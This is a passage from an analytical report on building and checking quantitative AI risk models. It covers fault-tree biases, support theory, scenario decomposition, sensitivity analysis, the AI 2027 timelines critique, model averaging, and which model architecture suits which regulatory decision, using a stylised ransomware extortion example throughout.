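Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing share. People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and put it under a named one (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree listed everything important (credibility). A modeller could address the first by asking experts to list causes themselves before they see the tree, the second by defining each branch more exactly, and the third by telling the panel that the tree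 is incomplete.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account of such effects. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

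P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing an event in more detail, called unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose an expert's support is 3 for "the attacker gets in" and 7 for "the attacker is kept out". The expert's estimate that the attacker gets in is then 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. If the modeller describes the first event as "the attacker gets in through a fake email, outdated software, a supplier's account or some other way", and its support rises to 4.5, the estimate becomes 39%. If the modeller unpacks only the second event, by listing everything that might keep the attacker out, and its support rises to 10, the estimate falls to 23%, even though the firm and the attacker are the same in all three cases.

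This helps explain why a long list of routes can make harm look too likely, since separate estimates for each route tend to add up to more than a single estimate covering all of them. Likewise, a long list of ways an attack could fail tends to make success look less likely.

The theory does not fit every result. It implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* where the total was higher in some cases and lower in others. Unpacking can also lower a judgement if the description names unlikely parts. Because the direction of these effects varies, a modeller can't correct for them with a standard adjustment. Asking some experts how likely an attack is to succeed and others how likely it is to fail would at least show whether the two groups' answers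 are consistent.

Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts exceed their estimate for the whole by less when they judge frequencies, such as how many attacks out of 100 will succeed, than when they judge probabilities. But the car question was already about frequencies, and the students still missed most of the removed causes.

### Five rules for when to stop

Murray and colleagues use five rules of thumb to decide how far to divide the probability of success. Here is how each would apply to disabling the backups, a step in the extortion example that succeeds 30% of the time.

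- **Split until an expert can estimate each part and the model includes every way AI could help.** To disable the backups, an attacker has to find them and then get an administrator's password. AI might help more with one than the other, so the modeller splits the step into two, at 60% and 50%. The product is still 30%.
- **Avoid steps whose outcome sends the attack down different paths.** The modeller might want to add whether a firm keeps its backups on its own server or with an outside company. Later steps would then need separate estimates for each kind of firm, so the modeller leaves this out.
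- **Leave out steps that the attack doesn't need.** Criminals may erase the records of their break-in to avoid the police, but they can lock the files without doing so. Adding this step at 70% would wrongly cut the 30% to 21%.
- **Leave out failures that an earlier step already covers.** Security software stops some attackers, but the estimate for getting in already allows for that. A new step for evading the same software, at 80%, would count those failures twice and lower the result by a fifth.
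- **Don't split if choosing the parts would add more error than it removes.** This usually applies when data show the outcome of a step but not how it came about. If insurers' files show that attackers disabled the backups in 30 of 100 break-ins, the modeller keeps the single figure.

The rule against branching paths can leave a common cause out of the model. Suppose half of firms keep backups on their own server, where attackers have a 50% chance of disabling them and then a 50% chance of locking the files. At the other firms, both chances are 10%. Both steps then succeed 13% of the time, but a model without branches gives 9%, because it multiplies the average chances of 30% for each step.

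The advice to split until every effect of AI is visible can also conflict with the advice to keep a figure that comes from data. The insurers' 30% describes past attacks and doesn't show whether an AI tool would help with finding the backups or with the password. A sensible compromise is to split the step and check the combined estimate against the insurers' figure. If the two parts multiplied to 18%, the modeller would know that one estimate was too low or that the split had missed a route.

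### Order-of-magnitude bands

Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that more complexity is worthwhile with the data now available. Jackson and colleagues report that the participants worried a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy while its results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. The participants suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. For example, if three rough estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of three, and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. These doubts are expert judgement about sparse data and do not come from a test comparing coarse and fine models.

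The most developed coarse method comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that an assessor can study a few threats in depth or many threats broadly, but rarely both. They choose breadth and defend it as "a mediocre answer to the right question".

Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its areas of knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item they write scenarios and trace the steps to harm. They then place each scenario on two scales:

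- **Likelihood** has nine levels. Each of the top eight covers a tenfold range, such as 1% to 10%, and the lowest is for events that are practically impossible.
- **Severity** has six levels, from at least $10 million in damage or one death up to at least $400 trillion or 500 million deaths.

A table converts each pair of likelihood and damage levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a 1% to 10% chance of between $7 billion and $40 billion in damage gets a 6. Assessors can also choose among eleven versions of the procedure. The shallowest cover broad groups of features, and the deepest examine individual features and how they interact.

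Broad bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but combining them loses information. All three steps of the extortion attack have a 30% chance of success, which puts them in the top band, 10% to 100%. From the bands alone, a modeller could conclude only that the whole attack succeeds between 0.1% and 100% of the time. Each further step would widen that range by another factor of ten. A modeller can avoid this by multiplying the best estimates first (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%) and converting only the result into a band. The method allows this because assessors estimate the conditional probability of each step.

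Bands also hide improvements. If firms halved the attackers' chance of disabling the backups, the success rate would fall from 2.7% to 1.35%. The expected harm would halve, but the likelihood would stay in the 1% to 10% band.

The final report card is also limited because it takes the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding up their risks. Suppose an AI system creates ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. Each one gets a 6, so the report card shows a 6. But there is a 40% chance that at least one of them happens, which would get a 7. Taking the maximum does avoid counting a scenario twice, which could easily happen because the categories overlap on purpose. A separate grid also shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of levels.

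A higher risk level doesn't always mean higher expected damage. A 90% chance of $150 million in damage has an expected damage of $135 million and gets a 4. A 0.15% chance of $8 billion has an expected damage of $12 million and gets a 5. Some regulators may want to rank rare disasters higher, which would fit Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage. But readers can't work out the expected damage from the levels alone.

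The likelihood scale includes everyday examples to help assessors judge small probabilities, and at least one is wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues place rolling a double six three times in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the correct probability is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who used this example to rate a similarly unlikely scenario would place it two levels too high.

### Detail in one scenario, coverage of many

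Splitting the extortion attack into a hundred steps would add no information about invoice fraud or attacks on power utilities. The total risk is the sum of the risks from all scenarios, and harm cannot be negative, so leaving scenarios out can only make the estimated total too low. If the scenarios in a model add up to $4 million a year, the true figure is at least $4 million. A regulator can then conclude that the risk exceeds a $3 million limit, but not that it is within a $5 million limit, however finely the modeller has divided each scenario.

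Jackson and colleagues report a similar view from the workshop, where participants suggested that many current methods produce lower bounds. Nobody has an objective criterion for how many scenarios are enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack methods. It is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical precedents. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios make up less than 2% of the 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. That percentage is a poor guide to the share of harm they cover, because many combinations are implausible.

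The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high and the scenarios don't overlap. Even then, the uplift from AI may not be a lower bound, because AI can reduce harm in the scenarios left out. Expected harm fell with AI in two of SaferAI's nine models. If AI adds $1 million of harm a year in the included scenarios and removes $500,000 in those left out, the modelled uplift is twice the true figure.

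Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category can account for missing scenarios, but the experiments with pruned trees suggest that people will make it too small. Suppose the listed scenarios cost $10 million a year and a panel estimates that "other" accounts for 14% of the total, as the students did. The total is then $11.6 million, but it should be $18.8 million if the right share is 46.8%.

Records of past losses may be a better guide where they exist. If the listed types of attack caused 60% of reported losses last year, dividing their estimated cost by 0.6 gives a rough total for all types. This works for the baseline, but the 60% share may change if AI makes new kinds of attack possible. Murray and colleagues include some new elements in their scenarios for this reason, although past losses cannot show how much those elements will matter.

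Experts can give only so many estimates, so modellers have to choose between dividing a few scenarios finely and covering more of them. With five levels of AI capability, an expert who can give 50 estimates could fill in ten factors for one scenario or two factors for each of five scenarios. Modellers could also assign rough bands to many scenarios and then divide only those that rank highest. This saves most of the work, but a scenario that the panel wrongly ranks low will never be examined closely. Examining one or two randomly chosen low-ranked scenarios in detail would give some idea of how often that happens.

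## Which kinds of model can outsiders check?

Regulators, rival researchers and the public have less to go on than the modeller, often only a published report. People use the word "transparency" for three separate things that could help them check a model. A readable structure lets them see which variables the model includes and how they connect. Traceable numbers let them find where each number came from and try a different value. A testable result is one that some event could show to be wrong.

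Outsiders can often check a model in one way but not in others. Gomez's loss-of-control score uses a formula that fits on one line, but no likely event would show whether the right answer was 1 in 60.5 million or 1 in 7,800.

### Reading each architecture

A causal chain such as Carlsmith's six premises is the easiest kind of model to read and recalculate. The numbers in a chain are harder to trace, because a conditional probability can contain a lot of unstated reasoning. For example, the extortion chain 0.30 × 0.433 × 0.485 doesn't show why the figures rise, so an outsider who doubts the 0.485 has to work out which attackers are left after the first two steps.

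Jackson and colleagues' January 2026 paper lists "structural transparency" as an advantage of Bayesian networks. Their example is an arrow from an AI model's autonomy to the scale of attacks, which lets readers trace a risk estimate back to its causes. They are right about the arrows, but a diagram leaves out the probability tables, which contain most of a network's assumptions. If the modeller publishes the tables, their numbers are easier to check than a causal chain's, because experiments can measure some of them. Readers can also look for missing arrows, such as the one between the two 65% nodes in TD_Pilditch's network.

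A simulation of events over time can have short, plain rules whose effects are hard to guess by reading them. In the extortion example, the rule "Each success attracts two newcomers who stay" doubles the year's harm. The modeller is often the only source for the rates in such rules. But a simulation predicts how events unfold as well as a total, so an outsider can compare it with records month by month.

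Any of the three kinds of model can produce a testable result if the harm is common enough. The causal chain that assumed independent steps predicted 6.5 successful attacks a year, and the Bayesian network predicted 15.1. A year with 14 successes would be more than 20 times as likely under the network's figure as under the chain's.

### Sensitivity analysis

Some checks need only the model. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an input and sees how far the result moves. The chain with three steps at 30% each gives an expected harm of $1.3 million. If the chance of disabling the backups could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the expected harm lies between about $860,000 and $1.7 million.

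Jackson and colleagues note in their September 2026 workshop paper that if large changes in a parameter barely affect the result, errors in that parameter matter less. When data are sparse, sensitivity analysis may instead show that the conclusions change across the parameter's plausible values. Their January paper suggests that developers also use the analysis to set intermediate limits below the intolerable level.

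Changing one input at a time gives too narrow a range when the inputs share a cause. With all three steps at 20%, the harm is $384,000, and with all three at 40%, it is $3.1 million. That is an eightfold range, compared with twofold when only one step changes.

Varying a model's numbers also does not test its structure. That requires building a second model of the same scenario on different assumptions. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Agreement between models should raise confidence, and differences help identify the assumptions that matter most. Even models with very different total risk estimates may rank the same defences in the same order.

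Weather forecasters combine models by weighting each according to its past predictive skill. AI risk models have no such track record. Agreement between them is also weak evidence if they share inputs, for instance if the same nine experts supplied the numbers for all of them.

### Shapley values

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide a change in harm among the factors behind it. A factor's share can depend on the order in which the analyst changes the factors, and Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order.

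Take again the baseline of 1,000 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $50,000 per success, or $1 million in expected harm. Suppose that AI doubles the attempts to 2,000 and raises the success rate to 3%, so the harm becomes $3 million. The two changes share the extra $2 million as follows:

| Order of the changes | Added by more attempts | Added by a higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts first | $1 million | $1 million |
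| Success rate first | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Average (the Shapley values) | $1.25 million | $0.75 million |

More attempts account for 62.5% of the increase. Comparing logarithms, as Murray and colleagues did, gives almost the same split.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the ranking of the factors stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A second expert might expect AI to raise attempts by only 20% but to triple the success rate. The total would be $3.6 million, close to the first expert's $3 million, but the success rate would now account for 85% of the increase. A regulator who saw only the totals would think the two experts agreed, even though they would recommend different defences.

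A stable ranking shows only that a model is internally consistent, since all the experts may share the same mistaken view.

### Back-testing and pre-registered predictions

An analyst back-tests a model by feeding it past conditions and comparing its output with what happened. Insurers can check flood models against flood records. But according to the workshop paper, the AI catastrophes of most concern have not occurred, and there is little documentation of near misses. Even in cybersecurity, sources disagree widely about the damage from attacks, and databases of software flaws typically do not record AI's role in exploiting them.

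Models of rare events would be hard to check even with perfect records. Righetti's two annual rates for a deliberate epidemic are 0.15% and about 1%. The chance of ten years without one is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher, so such a decade would barely help anyone choose between them.

An uplift trial can test part of a model much sooner. Suppose the extortion network gives someone with the strong tool a 50% chance of getting into a firm. The modeller publishes a prediction, before the trial, that about ten of 20 novices will succeed when they use the tool on a test system. If only four do, the 50% is almost certainly wrong for novices like these, because it would produce four or fewer successes in only about one trial in 170.

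If eight succeed, the result is compatible with a success rate of 50% but also with 30%. Over three such steps, the chance of a complete attack would be 12.5% at the higher rate and 2.7% at the lower, so a small trial can leave a large uncertainty in the total. The trial also doesn't measure how many criminals would try or how much their victims would lose.

A modeller should compare a trial's data with the model's estimates before putting the data into the model, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. Afterwards, the model will match the data because it has been fitted to them. Publishing the prediction in advance, as Murray and colleagues plan to do, also stops a modeller from adjusting some other parameter to explain away a bad result.

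### Validity tests for a network

The January paper borrows another set of tests from psychometrics, the study of how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Jackson and colleagues adapt five of the seven tests in a framework that Pitchforth and Mengersen published in 2013:

| Test | Question for a network of cyber risk |
|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Do the nodes and arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold? |
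| Face validity | Do specialists agree that the model appears to measure what it should? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole subject, or does it lack a key variable such as the manipulation of employees? |
| Concurrent validity | Do its outputs move with other signs of risk, such as red-teaming results? |
| Predictive validity | Given earlier data, does it correctly predict new incidents? |

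Anyone with a diagram can start checking a network's nomological, face and content validity, even if the network has no numbers yet, as in the paper's phishing example. But specialists can approve a diagram without noticing what it lacks. Mechanics who saw a fault tree with missing branches, for example, mostly overlooked the omissions.

Red-teaming results may also be inputs to the network, in which case its outputs will follow them automatically. A fair test of concurrent validity would use results that the modeller kept out of the network.

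The paper's examples for predictive validity are two campaigns from 2025. One is the extortion of 17 organisations with an AI coding agent. The other is an espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anyone who builds a network now already knows about both and can easily choose arrows and numbers that would have "predicted" them. Incidents that happen after the modeller publishes the network are a much better test, but the test needs many of them, because a model that gave an attack a 5% chance may still have been right even if the attack happened.

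### The dispute over AI 2027

In 2025, an outsider was able to critique a well-known simulation in detail because its code was public. That April, the AI Futures Project had published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The project supported the story with a simulation that forecasts when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the work of the company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The simulation does not estimate how much harm would follow.

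The simpler of its two versions starts from the "time horizon" measure used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The modellers started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

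titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, showed how much this curve decides on its own. The author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, added up the time for an endless series of doublings:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The curve also makes the target matter less. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out the model's allowance for AI speeding up research, the times to reach these targets are:

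| | A month and a half | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

The 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right. titotal found two curves that fitted them about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. The 10% mattered just as much, but the original model gave it no uncertainty. The series above adds up to 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%.

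Some of the numbers were also hard to trace. The model's second version began with the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had adjusted by judgement. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed those dates.

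The most productive check was to run the model backwards. This implied that AI tools had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its normal speed, although the modellers believed the tools had helped slightly. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the modellers published in December 2025, traces this to a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the superhuman coder stage. Halfway between those points, the code gave a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. The modellers had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

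Fixing the bug alone moved the forecast about nine months later. All the corrections from the critics titotal and Peter Johnson and from the modellers themselves moved the median in one forecaster's version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The modellers kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that progress has to speed up to reach it. They reply that someone who starts the curve at a nanosecond should make the first doubling longer to match, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% rather than 5%. They admit they are still very uncertain about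 the curve's shape.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released the same month, replaced the simulation. With median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's superexponential case. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, one to counting the computing power that experiments need, and one to revised parameters. Of that last year, 0.6 years came from METR's measure rising more slowly than predicted, so new data account for only about an eighth of the change.

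The choice of curve still mattered a lot. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, assuming steady doubling delayed full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, moved that date to 2030. The project says that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Visitors to its website can change the parameters.

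How closely a model has to match the past is a matter of judgement. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought titotal demanded too close a match in several places. The modellers also give backward runs limited weight because the early data are noisy. But an impossible result, such as tools that slow down the people they help, is a warning even when the data are poor.

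Publishing the code did not guarantee that anyone would check it properly. The *AI 2027* team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text. One reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, experimented with the code and set the probability of the superexponential curve to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but still missed many of the problems that titotal found.

Much of this applies to models of harm. In the extortion simulation, the rule about newcomers plays the same role as the superexponential curve, and two such rules can fit a year of records equally well. A modeller can also run a harm model backwards with little effort, a check the AI 2027 modellers had not done on their own model before publishing. But a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe may never be tested as clearly as a forecast of a superhuman coder, which will eventually prove early, late or right.

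### Probabilities of human extinction

Some critics think policy should not use numbers that lack such a test. The best-known statement of this view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reposted in 2026 because they thought the estimates had become no more rigorous. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

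A forecaster can reason from similar past cases, as car insurers do with accident records. Narayanan and Kapoor find no past case similar enough to extinction caused by AI. People have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage doesn't make it better evidence.

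Their concern is with governments, which they think owe an explanation to the people burdened by rules such as limits on the open release of AI models. They do not object to forecasting in general, or to companies using such estimates in their own decisions.

The AI 2027 modellers respond to critics of untested models that people have to act on some view of the future anyway. Someone who enrols in law school without considering AI is implicitly assuming that it won't upend legal careers soon. The alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, which is harder to criticise. With an explicit model, readers can see which arguments the modellers rely on and say where they disagree.

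The AI 2027 dispute supports this reply. The two sides argued about the length of successive doublings and one line of code, when they might have argued about whether AI was moving fast. But finding a disagreement doesn't resolve it, and the curve is still a matter of opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to treating the resulting date or probability as authoritative, though not to using the model to organise the argument. Their doubts also don't show that the risk is small, since an unreliable estimate can be too low or too high.

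The objection is weaker for cyber attacks, because past attacks are a reasonable guide to the risk without AI, and trials can measure some of what AI adds.

### Limits on openness

Publishing a full model of deliberate misuse can help criminals, because a chain that lists every step of an attack with its success rate shows them which step most needs improving. Participants in the workshop supported sharing broad findings widely but giving detailed scenarios, parameters and some parts of the structure only to trusted technical bodies. Under this "tiered disclosure", each recipient would get the detail that its security clearance or legal mandate allows. Software companies face a similar choice when they announce a flaw, because the announcement helps customers protect themselves but can also help attackers.

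The participants thought that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which may be more sensitive and less transferable to other settings. Without those values, outsiders can check less. Suppose a developer publishes the three steps of the extortion attack and the overall success rate of 2.7%, but not the rate for each step. The rates could be 30%, 30% and 30%, or 90%, 30% and 10%. If an AI tool made the hardest step certain to succeed, the overall rate would rise to 9% in the first case and 27% in the second, and members of the public could not tell which risk they faced.

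Someone with full access therefore has to check on their behalf. Jackson and colleagues report support for having developers build at least the baseline models while external evaluators challenge them with independent information. They add that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not also audit it. A developer that discloses a dangerous scenario before it has a fix could face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, so participants suggested "safe harbour" rules to protect those who report in good faith.

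## Which architecture suits which decision?

A regulator deciding whether to block an AI system needs to know whether its risk could exceed a limit. A company choosing between two safeguards needs to know which one prevents more harm, and it can often choose correctly even if its estimate of the total harm is badly wrong. A model that suits one decision may therefore not suit the other.

Jackson and colleagues report a similar view from the workshop behind their September 2026 paper. The 22 participants, who worked on AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, did not settle which structure fits which kind of AI risk. But a consensus was emerging that the field needs several models, partly because a single model used for every question is likely to distort some answers.

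The paper compares two proposals, and its authors include people who worked on each. SaferAI's "scenario-based" proposal estimates the yearly damage from one specified attack at a time. The "network-based" proposal, from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, estimates the probability that a threat has crossed a threshold, which might require a developer to pause deployment or undergo an audit. It leaves out the details of individual attacks. The labels are a little misleading, since SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks too.

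### Enforcing a threshold

For a regulator enforcing a limit, the worst error is usually clearing a system that exceeds it. Suppose the limit is $5 million of expected harm a year, and the true figure is equally likely to be $1 million, $3 million or $8 million. The average is $4 million, so a regulator who looks only at the average will clear the system. A regulator who wants to be 90% sure that the harm is within the limit will not, because there is a one in three chance that it is over. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, which current models rarely provide because they leave out so many scenarios.

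A regulator doesn't always need an elaborate model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) reproduces a scale from the risk analyst Paté-Cornell that runs from naming a hazard, through worst cases, plausible upper bounds and best estimates, to a full set of risk curves. If a plausible upper bound is still under the limit after allowing for scenarios the model leaves out, the regulator can stop there.

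The wording of the limit also affects the choice of structure. A careful causal chain is enough for a limit on average harm, but a limit on the chance of a very bad year requires a model that includes common causes, such as an AI tool that all the extortionists share.

Banks have met another problem with such limits. They often use value-at-risk, the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. As Touzet and colleagues point out, this figure doesn't measure how large losses are on the other 5%. A bank that loses $2 million on its worst days could have the same value-at-risk as one that loses $200 million. A rule that allows a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage from AI would have the same problem unless it also limited the average damage in those worst cases.

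Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds set in advance to need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. This seems right, because a developer will contest a decision if two competent teams can follow the same procedure and get opposite answers. Workshop participants also generally agreed that updates should happen when new evidence appears, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the failure of a core assumption, and not only on a schedule.

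### Ranking safeguards

Take the extortion example again, and suppose that firms can afford only one of two safeguards. Offline backups would halve the attackers' chance of disabling the backups. Updated software would cut their chance of getting into the network by a third. Three of the models from earlier sections give these results:

| Model | Expected harm a year | Harm prevented by offline backups | Harm prevented by updated software |
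|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with independent steps | $1.3 million | $0.65 million | $0.43 million |
| Bayesian network in which each attacker has a strong or weak AI tool | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Simulation in which each success attracts newcomers who stay | $6.3 million | $4.1 million | $3.0 million |

The totals differ almost fivefold, but all three models favour the backups. Jackson and colleagues call this ordinal agreement and consider it a good sign, one that may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

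In this case, though, the models' agreement is very little reason to trust the ranking, because all three multiply the same three steps and so must rank any safeguard by how much it lowers the chance of a complete attack. They also assume that attackers earn nothing unless they disable the backups, but real extortionists can steal a firm's data and threaten to publish it instead. If they could still collect the same ransom from half of the firms that the backups protect, the backups would cut harm in the chain by only 25%. Updated software would still cut it by 33%, because attackers who never get in can't steal anything. The ranking would reverse in all three models.

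Missing scenarios can mislead in the same way. Jackson and colleagues say that lower-bound estimates may be good enough for ranking safeguards, but this holds only if the safeguards affect the missing scenarios about equally. Suppose a model covers $4 million of a true $10 million in yearly harm. A safeguard that halves only the modelled harm prevents $2 million. One that cuts all harm by 30% prevents $3 million, but the model counts only $1.2 million of that and so ranks it below the first.

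A good model structure for ranking safeguards includes the step that each safeguard acts on and the attackers' next best option. The rest can be crude. A second model used as a check should differ in an assumption that could change the ranking, such as how attackers get paid.

### Choosing what to test next

A test is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Suppose the extortionists share one AI tool, which is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the regulator acts if expected harm exceeds $2 million. The current estimate is $3.0 million. A trial of the tool would move it to $6.0 million if the tool is strong and to about $50,000 if it is weak, so the trial could show that the regulator has no reason to act. A survey to find out whether there are 200 or 280 attempts a year would move the estimate to $2.5 million or $3.5 million. Both are over the limit, so the survey could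 not change the decision.

The model's structure affects how valuable a test appears. In the chain with independent steps, learning that the tool gets attackers into half of the firms raises the estimate from $1.3 million to $2.2 million. In the network, the estimate becomes $6.0 million, because the same result shows that the tool is the strong one, which also helps attackers with the backups and the files. A small Bayesian network with a node for each common cause is the natural choice here, even if most of its numbers are rough.

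Where nobody has built such a network, analysts can ask experts directly for useful questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions about AI risk. The researchers describe the resulting trees as simplified Bayesian networks. The trees take less work to build than a full risk model because they link only the events that would most change someone's mind.

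### Averaging several models

Someone with several models of the same risk has to decide how to combine them. Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging, in which each model's weight is the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far:

combined forecast = w₁ × forecast₁ + w₂ × forecast₂ + …

Suppose a modeller gives equal weight to the chain, which predicts 6.5 successful extortion attacks a year, and the network, which predicts 15.1. The combined forecast is 10.8. Suppose 14 attacks then occur that year. The probability of exactly 14 attacks was 10.4% under the network and 0.37% under the chain. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two gives new weights of 97% for the network and 3% for the chain, and the next forecast is 14.8.

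Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, tested the method on two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. They weighted five forecasts for each place using the previous 25 days of data. Before averaging, the five forecasts were overconfident. The temperature should have fallen between the lowest and highest of them about 67% of the time, but did so only 29%. After averaging, the 67% ranges contained 66.9% of temperatures and the 90% ranges contained 90.0%. The method's central forecast also had an average error 8% smaller than the best single forecast's.

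In this study, the averaged ranges were about twice as wide as those from the raw forecasts, at 5.3 degrees instead of 2.5, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as sharper, or narrower. They were narrower only than ranges based on past temperatures alone. The widening is the more useful lesson for AI risk, because the spread between a handful of models is likely to understate how uncertain people should be.

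Forecasts that share their sources also get lower weights. On one June day in Packwood, Washington, the forecast closest to the actual temperature had a weight of only 3%. It started from the same agency's data as two others and had made nearly the same errors, so it usually added little. A Canadian forecast with larger errors had a weight of 24% because its errors overlapped less with those of the other forecasts. Weather forecasters can measure this overlap because they see the errors every day, but nobody can measure it for three models of an AI catastrophe.

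Even in weather forecasting, combining forecasts with weights fitted to a short record can do worse than weighting them equally. Hamill (2006), in *Comments on “Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System”*, combined 14 forecasts that were equally good by design. On a scale where 0 is no better than past averages and 1 is perfect, weights fitted to 40 days of data scored 0.35, and equal weights scored 0.38. With 22 years of data, both scored 0.41. Bishop and Shanley (2008), in *Bayesian model averaging's problematic treatment of extreme weather*, used idealised experiments to show that Bayesian model averaging tends to give unreliable probabilities for extremes, which a model of catastrophe has to estimate.

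When a harm is rare, experience would hardly change the weights given to competing models. Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15% and another puts it at 1%, Righetti's figures without and with further AI progress. After ten years without an epidemic, weights that started equal would have shifted to 52% and 48%. Until there is a record to learn from, modellers would do better to weight plausible models equally and publish each result beside the average. If a regulator's limit were 0.8%, the average of 0.58% would hide that one model's estimate is above the limit.

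### Guarantees instead of probabilities

For some events, a regulator may not want a probability. Touzet and colleagues compare five industries and find that all of them combine probabilistic and deterministic analysis. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a severe accident, assume bad conditions and check whether the system copes, without estimating how likely the accident is.

| Industry | Deterministic element | Use of probabilities |
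|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive a major coolant leak combined with the worst single failure of a safety system | Frequency of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Likelihood and severity ratings for other hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for how severe a software flaw is, regardless of how likely an attack is | Expected losses in dollars |
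| Finance | Stress tests against a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession | Losses that a bank should rarely exceed |
| Submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Mainly new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. The nuclear industry, by contrast, learned the value of probabilistic estimates from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. The cybersecurity example is the weakest of the five because a severity score doesn't provide any guarantee.

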